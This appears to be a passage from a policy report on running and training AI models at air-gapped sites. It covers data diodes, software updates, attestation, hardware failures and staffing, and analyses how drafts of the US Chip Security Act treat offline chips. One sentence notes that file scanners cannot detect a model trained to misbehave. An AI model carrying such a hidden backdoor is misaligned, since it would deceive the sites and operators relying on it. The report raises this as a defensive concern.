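|---|---|---|---|
| Large simulations run offline | El Capitan's classified work and 2025 benchmark | 44,544 chips | Strong |
| Finished AI models run offline (inference) | OpenAI's o3 on Venado | A machine with 2,560 chips | Strong, but the number of chips in use is unknown |
| Developers adapt existing models offline (fine-tuning) | Livermore's plans and software | None | Weak |
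| Someone has trained a frontier model wholly offline | No documented case | None | None |

Several kinds of evidence make a strong case that large simulations are run offline. Livermore has published the machine's hardware count, the date of the switch and the start of classified use, and an outside ranking lists its speed. However, the largest simulations with published details are unclassified, such as the wind tunnel simulation LeGendre and Bertsch describe, which used 4,096 nodes, or 16,384 chips. Livermore hasn't said how much of the machine its classified jobs use.

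Venado isn't the only example of offline inference. The Pentagon has also run Claude and other commercial models on its classified networks, as the account of Maven showed. The Los Alamos case is more specific because the model, the machine and the number of chips are all known, while the military announcements don't give all three.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, such as an agency's own documents. Livermore's plan for assistants trained on classified data probably involves it, and the laboratory has the software, but a plan and a software package don't add up to a finished model. Even so, it would be surprising if nobody had done it, because fine-tuning takes so little computing. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). For a model with 30 billion parameters and a billion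 tokens of documents, that gives:

6 × 30 billion × 1 billion = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations

A server with eight H100-class chips, running at 35% of its rated speed, would finish in about 18 hours. Any of the offline sites described so far could probably spare one server for a day.

Training a frontier model from scratch is much harder, but El Capitan is large enough to make it conceivable. AMD rates each of its chips at about 980 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 35% of that speed, the whole machine would perform:

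44,544 × 980 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

Livermore's supercomputer would need about 76 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that lawmakers have used to define frontier models. Venado would need more than three years. Livermore would have to suspend its weapons simulations for those 76 days, which is a good reason to doubt that it has done such a run.

The training process itself doesn't require the internet. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data over the cluster's internal network. The training text has to be brought in, but 20 trillion tokens at about four bytes each come to only 80 terabytes, a twentieth of the size of El Capitan's protein dataset. Staff could carry that in on a few disks. Images and video would take up more space. The larger obstacles are practical, such as getting engineers, software fixes and spare parts to an isolated machine for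 months.

OpenAI's current policy of training frontier models without access to the live internet supports this view. But the company's clusters still have outside connections for monitoring and testing, so they don't show that a developer could operate without any.

### What classification hides

Governments often keep a classified machine's work secret but publish its size, because suppliers want to advertise the sale and laboratories want credit for a fast computer. LeGendre and Bertsch published a chart of how many jobs of each size El Capitan had run, but its data stop on 16 March 2025, the day before the switch. Outsiders can still learn that the machine has 44,544 chips, but not how many of them worked on a given job, whether the job was AI or simulation, or how often it failed.

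Some machines may be missing from the public record. No law requires intelligence agencies to enter their computers in the TOP500, and France kept Asgard's capacity secret. Private developers can also keep their clusters secret for commercial reasons.

A lack of public evidence counts against a claim only if the activity would probably have become public. Offline fine-tuning would usually stay secret. If there is an even chance that a weapons laboratory has done it, and only one such project in 20 becomes known, hearing nothing lowers the chance only from 50% to about 49%.

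A frontier training run would be harder to conceal than fine-tuning because it needs a huge number of chips, a large power supply and many staff. As an invented example, if the chance that someone has done one offline starts at 10%, and six in ten such runs would leave a public trace, then finding no trace lowers the chance to about 4%. The lack of a trace is therefore some evidence against a secret frontier run, but almost none against secret fine-tuning.

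As governments build more classified computing capacity, a lack of public reports will become weaker evidence that no one has trained a large model offline. Once Amazon has expanded its classified regions, an agency could train one on machines Amazon had already announced, and outsiders would see no new building or power line to make them suspect it.

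## What does it take to keep an offline cluster working?

Chips in an offline cluster compute as fast as connected ones, but staff have to use a controlled route to bring in everything that normally arrives over the internet, such as training data, new models, software fixes, licences and help from the manufacturer. Very little may go out. For a site that runs finished models, this mostly means waiting longer for new ones. Training large models offline is harder, because thousands of chips have to work at once, and when chips stop, engineers have to find out why quickly.

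### Moving data and models in

A training corpus of 30 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, comes to 120 terabytes. Vendors sell one-way links that carry 10 gigabits per second. One of them, listed in a NATO catalogue as NATO's *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE*, has Danish certification for material up to Cosmic Top Secret, the alliance's highest classification. A server on the open network sends data down a single optical fibre to a server on the closed network. At full speed, the corpus would take:

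120 trillion bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 96,000 seconds, or about 27 hours

A one-terabyte model, the size assumed earlier for o3, would take 13 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. OPSWAT sells links at 100 megabits, 1 gigabit and 10 gigabits per second, and the fastest version of Owl Cyber Defense's *Owl Talon Torrent* reaches 100 gigabits.

| Link speed per second | 120-terabyte corpus | 1-terabyte model |
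|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits | 111 days | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit | 11 days | 2.2 hours |
| 10 gigabits | 27 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 gigabits | 2.7 hours | 80 seconds |

Real transfers are slower because the receiving server can't request lost data, so the sender usually has to transmit some of the data more than once. But even at half speed, a 10-gigabit link would deliver the corpus in a little over two days.

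The security checks take more effort than the transfer itself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026), part of the government's security rules, requires staff who import data by hand to scan all of it for malicious code and for active content, such as scripts that run when someone opens a file. Anything that fails the scan goes into quarantine until someone reviews it.

For plain text, this is manageable. Suppose the corpus has 30 billion documents and one in a million fails a check. Reviewing those 30,000 documents at five minutes each would take one person 2,500 hours, more than a working year. But the site can leave them in quarantine, since losing a millionth of the training data won't noticeably affect the model. Scanning the corpus would take two weeks on a machine that handles 100 megabytes per second, or less than a day and a half on ten such machines.

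Software is harder to bring in, because scanners look for code and one missing file can stop a whole package from working. With AI models, a scanner can find malicious code hidden in the file but can't detect whether someone has trained the model to misbehave, so a cautious site has to test the model as well.

Sites without a link have to use disks. In an older policy, CNSS warns that removable media make malware infections and leaks significantly more likely, and tells US agencies to use them only where the mission requires it. A permanent link removes the need for disks, but NATO requires a separate security accreditation for every installation of the Danish-certified device, so a site may wait a long time before it can start its 27-hour transfer.

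### Following a software update

Servers need a driver to use their GPUs. On a connected cluster, an administrator can download and install a new version in an afternoon. At an offline site, staff first download it to a connected computer, along with every package it depends on, because the installer can't fetch anything that is missing. They check the vendor's digital signature and scan the files. Careful staff also test the update on a small unclassified copy of the cluster.

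The package then crosses on a disk, over a one-way link or through a cross-domain solution, a gateway that filters data passing between networks of different classification. Oracle (2026) delivers updates for its isolated regions through such a gateway or offline, and the customer's staff install them. Staff also have to record each transfer. The Australian rules require secret and top-secret sites to check their transfer logs in full at least once a month. If an update fails because of a missing file, the process starts again.

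One update often requires another. A new model may need newer software, which in turn needs a newer driver. The problem is worst with new chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the GPU cluster management company Lablup, describes a South Korean training project on 60 servers with Nvidia's B200 chips. Early on, programs failed to compile because Triton, a common tool for writing GPU code, did not yet support the necessary version of Nvidia's software. An offline team would have to import each fix before trying it, whereas a connected team can try fixes as they come out.

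*Classified AI factory from loading dock to live in record time*, a case study by the software vendor Spectro Cloud, is a rare account of this work at a classified site. A government contractor had spent ten months configuring servers by hand, with Nvidia engineers closely involved, and still didn't trust the result. It switched to Spectro Cloud's product with 30 days left. The team built a working cluster on an unclassified network within a week, then repeated the build on the classified side, where the vendors had no access.

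The day before launch, the maker of the cluster's scheduling software released a critical patch that affected every server. The team wiped the cluster, rebuilt it with the patch and launched on time. Spectro Cloud, which published the story to sell its product, doesn't name the customer or give the number of chips. The ten lost months also had more to do with configuring the cluster by hand than with the air gap. Still, the episode shows that an offline site can be updated quickly if its operators have automated the installation and rehearsed it off-site.

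New models have usually taken much longer. Microsoft spent 18 months bringing GPT-4 to an isolated network for US intelligence agencies (Manson, 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*). The work included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. The service went live in May 2024, almost 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public, and the agencies still had to test and accredit it. Copying a model of that kind takes minutes over a 10-gigabit link, so nearly all of the delay came from building the system around it.

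Later projects could reuse that kind of groundwork. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Los Alamos had it running on Venado by 28 August, a delay of four and a half months at most. The Pentagon's AI strategy now calls for vendors to make their latest models available to the department within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes the strategy memo as making this "a primary procurement criterion". Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, argued that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*.

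This is only a target, and the Pentagon could meet it on unclassified networks long before it does so on classified ones. But if classified sites come close to 30 days, the air gap will be a small disadvantage for users of finished models.

Some sites choose to update less often. Oracle advertises "infrequent patching" for its isolated regions. This is partly sensible, because outsiders can't reach the software to exploit its flaws and each import is another chance for malware to get in. But known faults, including ones that crash training runs, go unfixed for longer.

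### Licences and attestation without Nvidia's servers

Some Nvidia software needs a licence, including vGPU, which lets several virtual machines share one GPU. Connected customers can get licences from Nvidia's cloud as their machines start. For offline customers, Nvidia's *License System User Guide* describes a licence server that runs inside the site and doesn't connect to Nvidia.

An administrator logs in to Nvidia's web portal from a connected computer, assigns the site's purchased licences to its local licence server and downloads a file. Staff carry the file into the site and upload it to the server. The site's machines then borrow licences from the server and return them when they finish. The server needs only four virtual processors, 8 gigabytes of memory and 15 gigabytes of disk space. A site can also install a licence file directly on each machine instead of using a server.

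With current versions, the server's file is valid for three years from the day of download, so staff may need to repeat the import only before it expires or when they buy more licences. Forgetting could interrupt work, but that is easy to avoid. A site that gives each job whole GPUs may not need vGPU.

Attestation is slightly harder to move offline. It proves a chip's identity and can also confirm that the chip is running approved software. The GPU signs a report with measurements of its current state, and a program called a verifier compares them with reference values from Nvidia. The verifier also checks whether Nvidia has revoked the certificate behind the chip's signature, as it might if someone stole a key.

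The standard verifier, described in Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, can run on the site's own machines, but it still contacts Nvidia's cloud for the reference values and the certificate status. Intel, whose own attestation service can use Nvidia's local verifier, confirms this dependence. The standard verifier's checks will therefore time out at an air-gapped site.

Nvidia offers a product called Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of both kinds of information inside the site. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for air-gapped systems, though customers need an agreement with the company to get it. At a fully air-gapped site, someone still has to import new reference values whenever the site installs new GPU software. The certificate status is also only as current as the last import, so if Nvidia revoked a certificate the day after a monthly update, the site would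 keep accepting it for most of a month.

A site can train or run a model without attestation unless it has chosen to require the check before work starts.

### Failed chips and interrupted runs

The replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite comes from just six chips. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, studied Delta, a research supercomputer in Illinois with 1,056 Nvidia GPUs. Staff replaced four of its 448 A100s in 895 days and two of its 608 newer H100s in 146 days. Together, the chips had been in service for about 1,340 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one GPU running for a year), so the rate is:

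6 ÷ 1,340 ≈ 0.45% a year

A cluster of 10,000 chips would therefore replace about 45 a year. With so few failures recorded, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 1%, or roughly 20 to 100 chips a year. The rate for the H100s alone is 0.8%, but that is based on only two failures. Delta's GPUs were also busy only about half the time. Chips in a training cluster run under heavier load, so they may fail more often.

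Interruptions are far more common than replacements. When large models train, all the chips usually have to finish each step before any can start the next, so one fault can halt the whole job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs. It also cites Meta's earlier Llama 3 run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs.

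The table below scales these figures to 10,000 GPUs, assuming eight per server and a failure rate proportional to the number of chips.

| Source | What it counts | Per year at 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | GPUs replaced | About 45 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions to a training job | About 1,050 |
| Llama 3, cited by Lablup | Interruptions to a training job | About 1,700 |
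| Lablup | Failures of all kinds | About 2,200 |

A 10,000-chip training cluster should therefore have three to six interruptions a day but need less than one GPU replacement a week. Scaling failure rates by cluster size is only approximate. Meta's rate would give one failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, but Salpekar and colleagues put the actual figure at one every 18 minutes.

Most interruptions don't require a new part. The job regularly saves its progress in a file called a checkpoint, and after a fault it can often restart from there. Restarting on the same hardware was enough for 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs, according to two studies cited in *Leto* (2026), a paper on faster recovery. In many other cases, staff only need to reset a GPU or reboot a server.

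Software inside the cluster can handle much of this without the internet. Meta's 32,000-GPU job spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training despite the interruptions. At 100,000 GPUs, where a restart took up to ten minutes, the useful share would have dropped to 44%. Meta raised it to 80% by letting healthy parts of the cluster keep training while a failed part recovered. An offline cluster could use the same method once someone had imported the software.

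Offline sites need more spare parts because they can't count on a technician arriving with a replacement the next day. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers in reserve. Cui and colleagues estimated that a large job on GPUs like Delta's would need 5% extra capacity to be available 99.9% of the time. For 10,000 chips, that means 500 spares, enough for 11 years of replacements at 45 a year. At the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier, they would cost $25 million. But a connected cluster with the same availability target would need them too, so only part of that cost is due to the air gap.

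Parts other than GPUs also break. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovery from hardware faults, cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM and says many repairs need the vendor. If those rates apply to whole servers, a cluster of 1,250 servers would have 25 to 63 failures a month. An offline site that relied on the vendor for every repair would soon have many broken machines waiting to be fixed, so it has to train its own staff to do most repairs.

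### Why broken parts stay inside

A company with a failed drive normally returns it to the manufacturer under warranty. A classified site usually can't, because the drive may still hold secret files that somebody with the right equipment could recover. The *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020) from DCSA, the US agency that oversees security at defence contractors, requires staff to treat all media from a classified system as classified at the highest level of any data on that system, unless they carry out a formal transfer procedure. Staff can't check a drive that is too broken to read, so the simplest course is to destroy it and buy another.

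Circuit boards are less clear-cut. A GPU's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but the board also has small memory chips that keep their data, such as those storing its built-in software. A security officer might release a board after confirming what it can retain, or might decide that a warranty refund isn't worth the risk.

The refund isn't worth much to a large site. Destroying 45 GPUs a year at $50,000 each would cost $2.25 million, under half a percent of the $500 million that the 10,000 chips cost. Losing the manufacturer's diagnosis may matter more, because a returned part can show whether a fault was a one-off or a defect in the whole batch.

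### Staff and outside help

In the US system, everyone with access to classified material needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a work-related reason to see it, according to a copy of a defence security checklist in cyber.trackr.live's *DoD Compliance · STIG*. A technician who replaces a GPU must meet the same requirements as the analyst who uses it if the work would expose the technician to classified material. Clearances can take months, and few people both have one and know how to run a large AI cluster.

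Oracle estimates that one of its isolated regions needs about 50 staff from the customer or a partner at first, and fewer later as automation improves. If each costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, the total is $12.5 million a year, or 2.5% of the purchase price of 10,000 chips. The 216 chips in a three-rack site would cost about $10.8 million, so a staff of that size would cost more each year than the chips did to buy.

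The comparison is a little unfair, because Oracle's 50 people run a full cloud with over 200 services, and a site that runs one model could manage with far fewer. But covering even a single post day and night takes about five people, so staffing is proportionally the greatest burden for small sites.

The loss of remote support is harder to fix with money. In Lablup's case, training slowed because of a storage bottleneck that appeared when about 60 servers ran together but not in tests with two to four. Engineers from five organisations, including Nvidia and the storage supplier, found the cause by looking at the same live monitoring data, which most of them couldn't have seen at a classified site.

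Oracle offers on-call help for problems the site's staff can't solve, but the engineer on the phone can use only the information those staff are allowed to pass on. The Australian rules require a trusted official to review and digitally sign any data that leaves a secret or top-secret system. The DCSA form lists only plain text, web pages and three image formats as authorised for the transfer. An error log could go out as text after a review, but a copy of a crashed machine's memory, which is often more useful, isn't in a listed format and might also contain secrets.

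The faults that need the most expertise also take the longest to find. In Meta's job, 37 interruptions came from corrupted calculations, in which a chip produces wrong numbers and may not report an error. Engineers traced them to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days, and they built special tools for the work. If a hypothetical 90-day run had three such faults and the lack of outside help added three days to each, the run would finish nine days late. An offline developer could reduce the delay by hiring engineers as good as the vendor's, which a leading AI company can probably do more easily than a defence ministry.

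### Training methods that use the web

Basic training on text works well offline because the whole corpus can be loaded onto the cluster before the run begins. Newer methods are harder to run offline. They train AI agents by rewarding success on practice tasks, such as searching for information, writing software or using websites, and many of these tasks normally involve the internet.

Stored copies of the web, like the one OpenAI uses, can replace much of the live web. A 400-terabyte copy would take less than four days to send over a 10-gigabit link. For programming tasks, a site can import the public software libraries that programmers usually download. If another AI model grades the agent's work, that model also has to run inside the site, using chips that could otherwise be used for training.

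However, a saved copy of a website can't do what a live one does, such as accept a booking, send an email or show today's news. Developers can build imitation websites that respond to an agent's actions, but each one takes work and leaves out some of what the real site does. An agent trained only on imitations may do worse on real websites. Outsiders can't easily judge how much worse, because developers publish little about their training environments.

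Human feedback causes similar trouble. Developers pay large numbers of people to compare or correct a model's answers. A developer with an offline cluster would have to bring these people on site or send the answers out to them, and the site exists to prevent anything from being sent out. The developer could import feedback on an older model, but it wouldn't cover the new model's own mistakes.

Running a finished model is easier, because an analyst's AI assistant can do useful work without the web. Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 could read files users gave it but couldn't learn from them or from the internet. Microsoft designed it this way so that secrets from one user's questions wouldn't turn up in another user's answers. The model's knowledge of the world goes out of date, so the site still has to import news, reference material and new models.

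### Which burdens matter most

The table ranks the burdens from most to least serious for a site that trains large models. A burden "stops" work if the site can't overcome it with more time or money.

| Burden | Training a large model | Running a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| No live web | Stops some kinds of agent training, slows others | Stops tasks that need live information |
| No remote vendor support | Slows, by days for the hardest faults | Slows repairs |
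| Software updates | Slows, especially with new chips | Slows the arrival of new models by weeks or months |
| Hardware faults and repairs | Slows if spares run out, otherwise adds cost | Adds cost |
| Cleared staff | Adds cost, and can delay the start | Adds cost, heavily at small sites |
| Scanning and review of imports | Slows the start by days or weeks | Slows each new model slightly |
| Licences and attestation | Adds a little cost | Adds a little cost |
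| Volume of data | About a day on a fast link | Minutes on a fast link |

Hardware faults disrupt inference less than training because a site can run many independent copies of a model. In the earlier example of 160 copies on Venado, one broken chip would stop one copy and reduce capacity by 0.6% until someone restarted that copy elsewhere. In an ordinary synchronous training run, the same fault would stop all 2,560 chips.

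A government can avoid most of the difficulties of offline training by having an AI company train the model on a connected cluster, then importing the weights and, if necessary, fine-tuning them on classified documents. Los Alamos imported the weights of o3 this way. But this doesn't help a developer that wants an air gap to protect its weights from foreign hackers, because the weights are created during training. That developer would have to train the model offline from the start and accept every burden in the table.

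## What do current laws, bills and vendor programmes say about offline chips?

The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, the main US proposal for tracking AI chips after export, has no clause about air gaps or offline sites. It could still accommodate them, because it would let the Commerce Department accept an inspection or a signed statement instead of a ping. Congress had not passed the Act by 8 December 2026. BIS already runs a programme that relies on inventories and site visits, which an offline data centre could comply with if it allowed the visits. Nvidia's tracking software is the least suited to offline sites because it works by sending data out.

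### How the Act changed between 2025 and 2026

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. The bill gave Commerce 180 days to make exporters ship AI chips "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification". Its definition of a mechanism was broad enough to include physical security, but exporters can't build an inspection into a chip before shipping it, so in practice the wording implied checking location by pings.

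A 15 July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* replaced "outfitted with" with "secured by" and listed on-site audits and certifications by American companies alongside pings. It also no longer required Commerce to study, for later rules, ways to check what a chip is computing or ways to change how an illicitly acquired chip works. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interpreted changing how a chip works as slowing it down or adding a kill switch. Either could have affected lawful offline sites as well as smugglers.

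The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act on 26 March (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42–0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered a further version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

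The table compares the four texts. The March column relies on clauses that Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) and on a summary in the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
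| What the check must establish | Where the chip is | Where the chip is | Whether the chip has gone to a "destination of concern" | Whether the chip has gone to a "destination of concern" |
| Named alternatives to pings | None | Audits and company certifications | Audits and company attestations | Audits and company attestations |
| What companies must report to BIS | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | The same failures, if Commerce decides to require it |

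A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. The newer wording is easier for a secretive site to comply with, because a ministry can keep secret which building its chips are in and still show that they haven't gone to China. The other clauses may not allow this.

The change in what companies must report works against offline sites. Under the 2025 wording, a company had to report only if it learned something, such as that a chip was at the wrong address, so a chip that had never answered a ping did not require a report. Under the 2026 wording, a failure to answer can itself be reportable. If Commerce required monthly pings from an offline machine with 2,700 GPUs, about the size of the French EXA1-HE, the machine would fail 32,400 checks a year, none of which would be evidence of smuggling.

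The June text softens this a little. Its final rule "may include" the reporting duty, which the committee's version had made compulsory, and companies would get a reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before they had to report it. That extra time doesn't help an offline site much if its mechanism isn't broken, because the site needs Commerce to assign it something other than a ping.

Both 2026 versions give Commerce grounds to do so. The committee's text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", and pinging an air-gapped chip isn't practicable. The June amendment instead ties the requirement to Commerce's own recommendations, which must be technically feasible and cost-effective. Commerce would have 210 days to send them to Congress in a report that could include a classified annex. Commerce could use the annex to describe arrangements for allied military sites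 without publishing them, in which case outsiders could not tell whether the arrangements were strict.

### Classified clouds in the United States

The Act covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it never covered Amazon's classified regions, El Capitan or Venado. Huizenga's June amendment adds an explicit clause that nothing in it directs Commerce to apply the rules to chips in the United States. Leaving out domestic chips excludes what could be the largest group of offline chips, since Amazon's expansion alone might add hundreds of thousands.

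But the exclusion depends on where a chip is, regardless of who owns it. American forces also run classified networks on bases abroad, so the Act's requirement would cover a server that the Air Force had shipped to Germany. Existing export law has a licence exception for many of the US government's own shipments, but the requirement applies whether or not a shipment needs a licence. Congress probably didn't intend to make the Pentagon prove to Commerce that it still has its own chips. Commerce could fix this in its regulations, or Congress could add a few words to the Act.

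If chipmakers install the checking software on every chip they sell, American sites will get it too. On an air-gapped machine, the software would receive no requests to answer. A security officer might still object to it and want a way to remove it. The June text makes removal easier because it does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to the hardware.

### An allied defence ministry

Asgard, the French military supercomputer, is a good test case because it uses American-designed chips, has no internet connection, and can be maintained only by French citizens with security clearance.

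Its existing GPUs would probably fall outside the main requirement, which applies to a chip that "is exported" or transferred once the rule takes effect. The rule would cover new racks and replacement parts. A 10,000-chip machine needs roughly 45 replacement GPUs a year, so it would slowly become a mixture of tracked and untracked hardware. A separate clause allows Commerce to verify the ownership and location of chips already exported, so the department could still check the older GPUs.

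The ministry's best option would be the audit. The amendment describes "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination" but doesn't specify who must carry them out. Commerce could insist on American inspectors, which France would presumably refuse, or it could accept a count by cleared French officials or by someone both governments trust. The outcome would depend on diplomacy and on how much confidence Commerce wanted in the count.

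Attestation, in which a company confirms that it can account for all the chips, has a demanding condition, although it looks easier. In the July 2025 draft, only an American company or its subsidiary could certify, and it had to keep "continuous and sufficiently secure control and operation" of the chips. The June text extends this condition to disposal and any repairs that the company carries out or directly supervises.

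Hewlett-Packard supplied Asgard but probably doesn't meet this condition, because France is unlikely to leave a classified military machine under an American company's continuous control. The British defence ministry's Google cloud is much more likely to meet it, since Google will hire a team in Britain to manage it. Oracle's isolated regions may or may not meet it, depending on who operates them. Oracle can probably attest to the chips in a region it operates, but if the customer operates the region, Oracle may know only what it originally installed.

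The June text also allows attestation by any "entity determined by the Secretary to be reliable", which could in theory include the French ministry itself. But the condition about control still refers only to American companies and their subsidiaries. This could mean that the condition applies only when an American company attests, so Commerce may accept the ministry's attestation. It could also mean that an American company must control the chips whoever attests, which would make the new category almost useless for sites like Asgard. The first reading gives the added words some purpose, but Congress could easily settle the matter by rewriting the sentence.

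Disposal makes chip counts harder to attest at classified sites. Whoever attests would need a record of each broken GPU that staff destroyed. Otherwise the count would fall short every year, and it would look as if chips were being stolen gradually.

Another clause would help allied ministries more, because it lets Commerce require mechanisms that "vary by geographical region and by party", depending on national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. Commerce could therefore demand pings from a new cloud company in a smuggling hub and accept an annual count from the French defence ministry, even if both bought the same chips. But Commerce doesn't have to make such allowances, so a ministry would depend on each administration's willingness to make them.

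The regulations must also explain how the rules would work in countries with data localisation or data privacy laws, and offer flexibility where those laws call for it. Military secrecy laws aren't mentioned, but they raise a similar problem, and a ministry could reasonably ask for the same flexibility.

Every version except possibly the final one lets Commerce keep a record of exported chips with the location and current user of each. France hasn't published Asgard's capacity, and such a record would reveal it to an American agency. In 2025 only holders of export licences or other authorisations had to answer Commerce's requests for this information, but the June text extends the requirement to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security. Commerce could therefore ask Asgard's supplier without going to the ministry.

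The amendment applies existing export law's confidentiality rules to the information, so journalists couldn't get it just by asking. Foreign spies are a more serious concern, because a single database listing the AI hardware of every allied military would be an attractive target. Allies would bear that risk without having a say in how BIS protected the database. Commerce could limit the damage by recording only a country and a total for classified sites, or by storing those entries on a classified system.

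### A private plant abroad

The June text applies only to products designed or marketed for data centres. It wouldn't cover a factory that uses a few workstation graphics cards to spot defects, but it would cover one that uses three racks of Nvidia's large systems for the same job.

A company has less standing than a ministry to refuse an inspector, so an audit is easier to arrange. It could also be affordable. If two visits a year cost $40,000 in total, a full three-rack installation of 216 chips would pay about 0.4% of its $10.8 million purchase price each year, or $185 per chip. A 10,000-chip site would pay $4 per chip. Neither sum is likely to decide whether the plant goes ahead.

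Attestation is less promising for a plant that runs its own machine, because no American company would continuously control the machine. The plant could let its American supplier run it, but a company that went offline to protect its secrets may not want that supplier in the building every day.

Location could matter more than cost. A drug maker in Switzerland and one in a country known for smuggling could face different requirements for identical clusters, since Commerce may consider the risk of diversion. The second company might have to connect its chips or do without the newest ones. That would be unfair to an honest company, though the same flexibility lets Commerce avoid a rigid rule for everyone.

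### What the waiver and kill-switch clauses do

The waiver covers "any requirements" of the section, but it would be very hard to use for sensitive sites. Under the June text, Commerce has to determine that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers haven't dealt with the availability of enough foreign chips that escape the rules. The text joins these conditions with "and", so all of them have to hold.

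A request to excuse an allied air-gapped laboratory would probably meet only the national security condition, since it has nothing to do with whether foreign chipmakers are taking Nvidia's customers. Commerce would also have to give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis and 30 days' notice, up from seven days in the July 2025 draft. This provision is meant to give the chip industry relief if it needs it, and the clause on varying mechanisms is a much more natural basis for treating offline sites differently.

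The kill-switch clause is more useful to offline sites. Under this clause, nothing in the amendment directs Commerce to require anything that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Act therefore wouldn't force Commerce to shut down chips that fail a location check. But the clause doesn't forbid Commerce from doing so, and another clause preserves its other enforcement powers. An allied government that wanted certainty would need the Act to prohibit such measures, or a purchase contract promising that the chips will keep running without outside permission.

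### Objections from industry and from supporters of tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could carry out the measures (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it.

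Even if Foster's account is right, it doesn't settle the question for offline sites, because Nvidia can write software that answers a ping but the ping can't cross an air gap. For those sites, the better answer to the industry group is that the recent versions accept an audit, which is neither new nor untested, since companies routinely count their equipment.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected that the mechanisms in the original bill could create new weaknesses in the chips. The concern is strongest for sensitive sites that stay connected, because an attacker can probe tracking code that answers outside messages. In response, Huizenga's later drafts do not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that undermine a chip's cybersecurity. The June version, however, changes "undermine" to "meaningfully undermine", which seems to allow small weaknesses. A military customer and Commerce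 may disagree about what counts as small. An audit avoids this dispute because it can work without new code on the chip.

Rehman, who supports stronger tracking and disclaims any legal expertise, makes the opposite complaint about the Act's "periodic" audits, arguing that they should be random or at very short notice, or operators will move incriminating things off-site before the auditors arrive. To cheat a chip inventory, an operator would mostly need to bring missing chips back, which is harder than hiding something, but weeks of warning would still help. The main obstacle to short notice at a classified site is that outsiders can't enter unannounced. Using cleared auditors who already work in the country would be one way to keep the notice short.

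Rehman also wants Commerce's record of locations and users to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty on AI. A complete record would make missing chips easier to notice. The case for including military sites abroad is weaker because a leak could do harm, although listing only the country and number of chips for those sites would preserve most of the record's value.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the Act, argued that every exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Act doesn't require a tag on every chip. But Warren's goal is only to know the country, and an allied ministry could meet it without giving an address.

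Staffing is a problem for both sides of the debate. The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's bill to require ten more BIS employees, at an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, but inspections abroad aren't among their listed tasks. If many offline sites chose audits, BIS would have to rely on its existing inspectors, ask Congress for more, or let someone else count the chips.

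### Where the defence bill stands

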